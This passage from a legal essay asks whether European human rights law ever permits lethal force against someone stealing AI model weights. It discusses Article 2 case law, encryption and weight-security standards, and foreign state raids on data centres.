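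This calculation would also justify killing people whom nobody thinks the police may kill. A company that publishes its weights gives them to every would-be murderer with suitable hardware, so it probably creates more danger than a thief who sells one copy. If that danger justified shooting the thief, it would also justify shooting an employee who was about to upload the file. The employee is acting lawfully and the thief is not, but that does not make publication any less dangerous, and the thief's crime is against property, which cannot justify lethal force.

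The number of people at risk can matter once the danger is clear and close. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), gunmen had taken some 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. The Court accepted that the security forces could pump in a dangerous gas before storming the building, although many hostages died. It found fault with the planning of the rescue and the medical care. The gunmen were already in the theatre with explosives, so nobody had to guess who might attack or whether the hostages were in danger.

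A government should worry about unlikely disasters, and can spend money on locks, vaccines and inspections to make them less likely. These measures spread the burden of caution across the public, whereas shooting the thief would put all of it on one person who is very unlikely to cause the disaster.

### Encryption, keys and copies

Even if the danger were clear and close, lethal force would still have to be absolutely necessary. Whether it is depends partly on how the owner has stored the weights.

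Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. Nobody can find a modern key by trying every possibility. If the owner has encrypted the drive and keeps the key in another building, neither the thief nor his buyer can read the file. Shooting the thief would therefore protect nobody, and a guard who knows about the encryption cannot honestly believe that it would.

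This protection has a gap because a server must hold a readable copy of the weights in its memory to run the model. That copy normally disappears when the power goes off, so a thief who pulls a server out of a rack gets little from it. But an employee with permission to use the weights may be able to copy them in readable form before he leaves, or a thief may also have stolen the key. In those cases the drive contains a working model.

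Shooting the man with the drive does not reduce the danger if an accomplice has already sent the same file over the network, or if the weights leaked last month. The owner's copies make no difference, since the danger comes from copies in other hands. A guard can seldom know whether the drive holds the only stolen copy, and the government would have to show that he had good reason to believe it did.

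Even a thief with the only readable copy may be easy to stop, because he is one person with a small object. A guard can shut a door or take the object from him. If he gets away, he still needs suitable hardware to run a large model. He may have to buy or rent it, which leaves records that the police can follow, as the Icelandic police followed the van hire agreements.

Pursuit is less certain to work for stolen weights than for stolen servers, because the thief could upload the file from a parked car before anyone found him. If the drive was readable and no other copy existed, a shot could be the only way to stop the file getting out. A court could still find a breach of Article 2, because even then the shot would be lawful only if the theft would put someone in clear and imminent danger.

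### What security standards ask for

The companies that hold the weights do plan for physical theft, but mostly by making it harder to get a usable copy. Anthropic's risk report names physical attacks as one of six ways in which someone might try to steal its weights. It then describes ten notable security measures, none of which involves a guard. They include:

- a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems;
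- a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights;
- a ban on using any device that the company has not authorised;
- a system that rejects commands from outside approved networks, even if the sender has a stolen password.

The first of these slows the theft. Anthropic says its weights are several terabytes in size. Under a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits a second on data leaving the building, a two-terabyte file would take nearly two days to transfer, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing and cutting the connection. The limit may also tempt thieves to carry the weights out on a drive instead, which is one reason to control devices and doors as well.

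Companies can use the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, companies should encrypt unreleased weights, track every copy, restrict entry to the places that hold them, and regularly check those places for intruders and unauthorised devices. The code does not cover when a guard may use force, and it could not add to the situations in which Article 2 permits it.

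If a company follows these standards, a stolen drive will often be useless to the thief, so lethal force would not be necessary to prevent danger. If police are guarding a site where the company has ignored the standards, the planning rule from *McCann* becomes important. A state would have trouble showing that it had done what it could to avoid using lethal force if it knew that the weights were dangerous and were stored unencrypted in a cupboard, and relied on armed officers to make up for it.

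Anthropic said its security measures were meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not insiders with lasting access to the weights or the most capable state-backed attackers. For more dangerous models, which could help a skilled team create new weapons, it recommended security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Such security would protect the public from far more thieves than an armed guard could, because many thieves will never enter the building.

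### What the guard can know

The Court judges a shooting by what the officer honestly believed, but an officer who sees a man leaving with a drive cannot tell what is on it. It might hold the weights of the company's newest model, the weights of an old one, an encrypted backup or payroll data. The officer also cannot tell whether there is a buyer, or who it is.

An officer might sincerely believe that anyone leaving with a drive could cause millions of deaths if the company's security chief had told him so beforehand. But this would repeat the mistake at Gibraltar, where the authorities passed on guesses to the soldiers as facts. The officer might escape blame while the state was held responsible for the briefing.

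Even the companies that build AI models are unsure how dangerous the models are. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", though it was significantly uncertain about its stronger models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that its filters against weapons misuse had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, including when it published the February report. An officer cannot determine the danger in the few seconds before a thief reaches the door if the company is still unsure after months of study.

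The weakest part of the argument is the lack of a clear and imminent danger, and the officer's honest belief does not make up for it either. He may believe, correctly, that the drive holds a powerful model and that somebody might use it to kill people next year, but that belief does not make the shot lawful.

One can invent facts under which later danger to life would justify lethal force. For example, the police might be listening to a group that has gained access to the controls of a hospital's life-support machines but needs a stolen model to get past the last safeguard. They hear that a courier will deliver the weights within minutes, that the drive is readable, and that the group will attack immediately. The officer at the gate knows this and has no other way to stop the courier. If he shot the courier, he could say with good reason that he was defending the patients. But the police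 could also warn the hospital, which would probably save the patients without anyone firing.

A private guard in England could raise the later danger more directly, because section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows reasonable force to prevent crime and the courts in *Kelly* applied it to crimes nobody could yet specify. He would still have to persuade a jury that it was reasonable to kill an unarmed man because of what an unknown person might do with a file. A guard who knows only that a man is stealing a drive has no grounds comparable to those of the soldiers in *Kelly*, who had reason to think they were facing active terrorists.

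### The duty to protect the public

A government might instead argue that its positive duty to protect life obliges its officers to stop dangerous weights from leaving, by shooting if necessary.

The leading case on that duty is *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In London in 1988, a former teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family complained that the police had ignored months of warning signs. The Court said that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from another person's criminal acts, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. It found no breach, because the police never had enough evidence of such a risk.

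Most of the government's argument fails because the duty to protect covers only measures "within their powers". It requires the police to use the powers they already have and does not give them new ones. In *Osman*, the Court added that the police must respect the rights of the person they suspect, and it did not blame them for failing to arrest the teacher when they reasonably thought they had too little evidence. If a lack of evidence can excuse the police for not making an arrest, the duty to protect can hardly require them to shoot someone on weaker evidence.

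The risk from stolen weights would also seldom trigger the duty in this form, because nobody can identify the future victims and the risk to them is not immediate. The Court has extended the duty to the public at large in some situations, for example in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), which concerned a man killed by criminals who included prisoners on release. A lawyer could compare a dangerous model to a dangerous prisoner, since the state may know that either could harm a stranger. That comparison might support a duty to make companies secure their weights. It does not justify lethal force by the guard, because the state's duty to supervise prisoners carefully does not permit it to shoot them when they fail to return from leave.

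In some cases the state must therefore act to protect life but may not use lethal force. If the police learn that a man intends to kill his neighbour next week, they may have to warn the neighbour, watch the man and arrest him if they can, but they may not shoot him at home to prevent the killing. If protecting the public could justify lethal force by itself, the list in Article 2(2) would have no purpose, because a government can describe almost any use of force as protecting somebody.

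Once a government knows that a particular model could help people commit mass murder, its duty under Article 2 may require it to regulate how companies store the weights, investigate thefts quickly, and warn other countries when a copy leaks. It is uncertain how far Article 2 requires any of this, because the Court does not seem to have decided a case about the theft of an AI model.

### Armed men from a foreign state

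The thieves most likely to want an unreleased model, and most able to take it, may work for a foreign government. They would probably try to steal it over the network or through an employee, so guards might have no one to use force against. But suppose a foreign state sends eight armed men to break into a data centre and leave by helicopter with the weights.

The ordinary rules are enough for most of the raid. If the men fire at the guards or threaten them with guns, the police may shoot in defence of persons without knowing whether the men are soldiers, spies or burglars. If the men are unarmed agents who have bribed a technician, the police may arrest them for committing a crime, but working for a foreign government does not make them a danger to anyone's life.

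Lethal force is harder to justify once the armed men have stopped shooting and are running for the helicopter. *Nachova* does not automatically rule out shooting them, because they have just committed violent crimes, but the officers would have to show that letting them go would create a very clear and imminent danger to someone. The police will often be able to show this, because men who have shot their way in may well shoot at whoever is blocking their way out. It is much more difficult to show once the helicopter is in the air and leaving.

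A state that wanted to avoid these limits by treating the raid as an act of war would have to rely on the exception in Article 15(2) for deaths "resulting from lawful acts of war". A state may suspend rights under Article 15 only in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and it must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why.

If the exception applied, a soldier could shoot at the men as they ran for the helicopter, which a police officer might not be able to justify. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may generally attack retreating enemy soldiers without showing that those soldiers are about to hurt someone, but they may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

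A theft does not become a war because a government calls it one. Stealing secrets is espionage, and states routinely do it to one another in peacetime. International lawyers disagree about whether a single armed raid by another state's soldiers starts an armed conflict, though many think any use of armed force between states is enough. Even if they are right, the conflict would also have to threaten the life of the nation before the state could use Article 15 to suspend any rights, and the loss of one company's model would not normally do that.

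The Court has been strict with states that did not declare an emergency. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the Russian army had bombed a village in Chechnya while fighting armed rebels. Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency there, and had not suspended any Convention rights, so the Court applied the ordinary peacetime rules and found a breach of Article 2.

A state might rely instead on *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), in which the Court took the Geneva Conventions into account even though Britain had not suspended any rights. But in that case British soldiers had detained a man during the invasion of Iraq, which was undisputedly an international war. It would be a weak precedent for shooting intruders at a data centre in a country at peace.

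The exception also would not turn a private guard into a soldier. It excuses the state for deaths caused by its lawful acts of war, but the guard remains a civilian with the same right to defend himself and his colleagues as at any other time. If his government expects an attack by foreign soldiers, it should send its own forces, give them clear orders, and move the weights or their keys somewhere safer before the attackers arrive.
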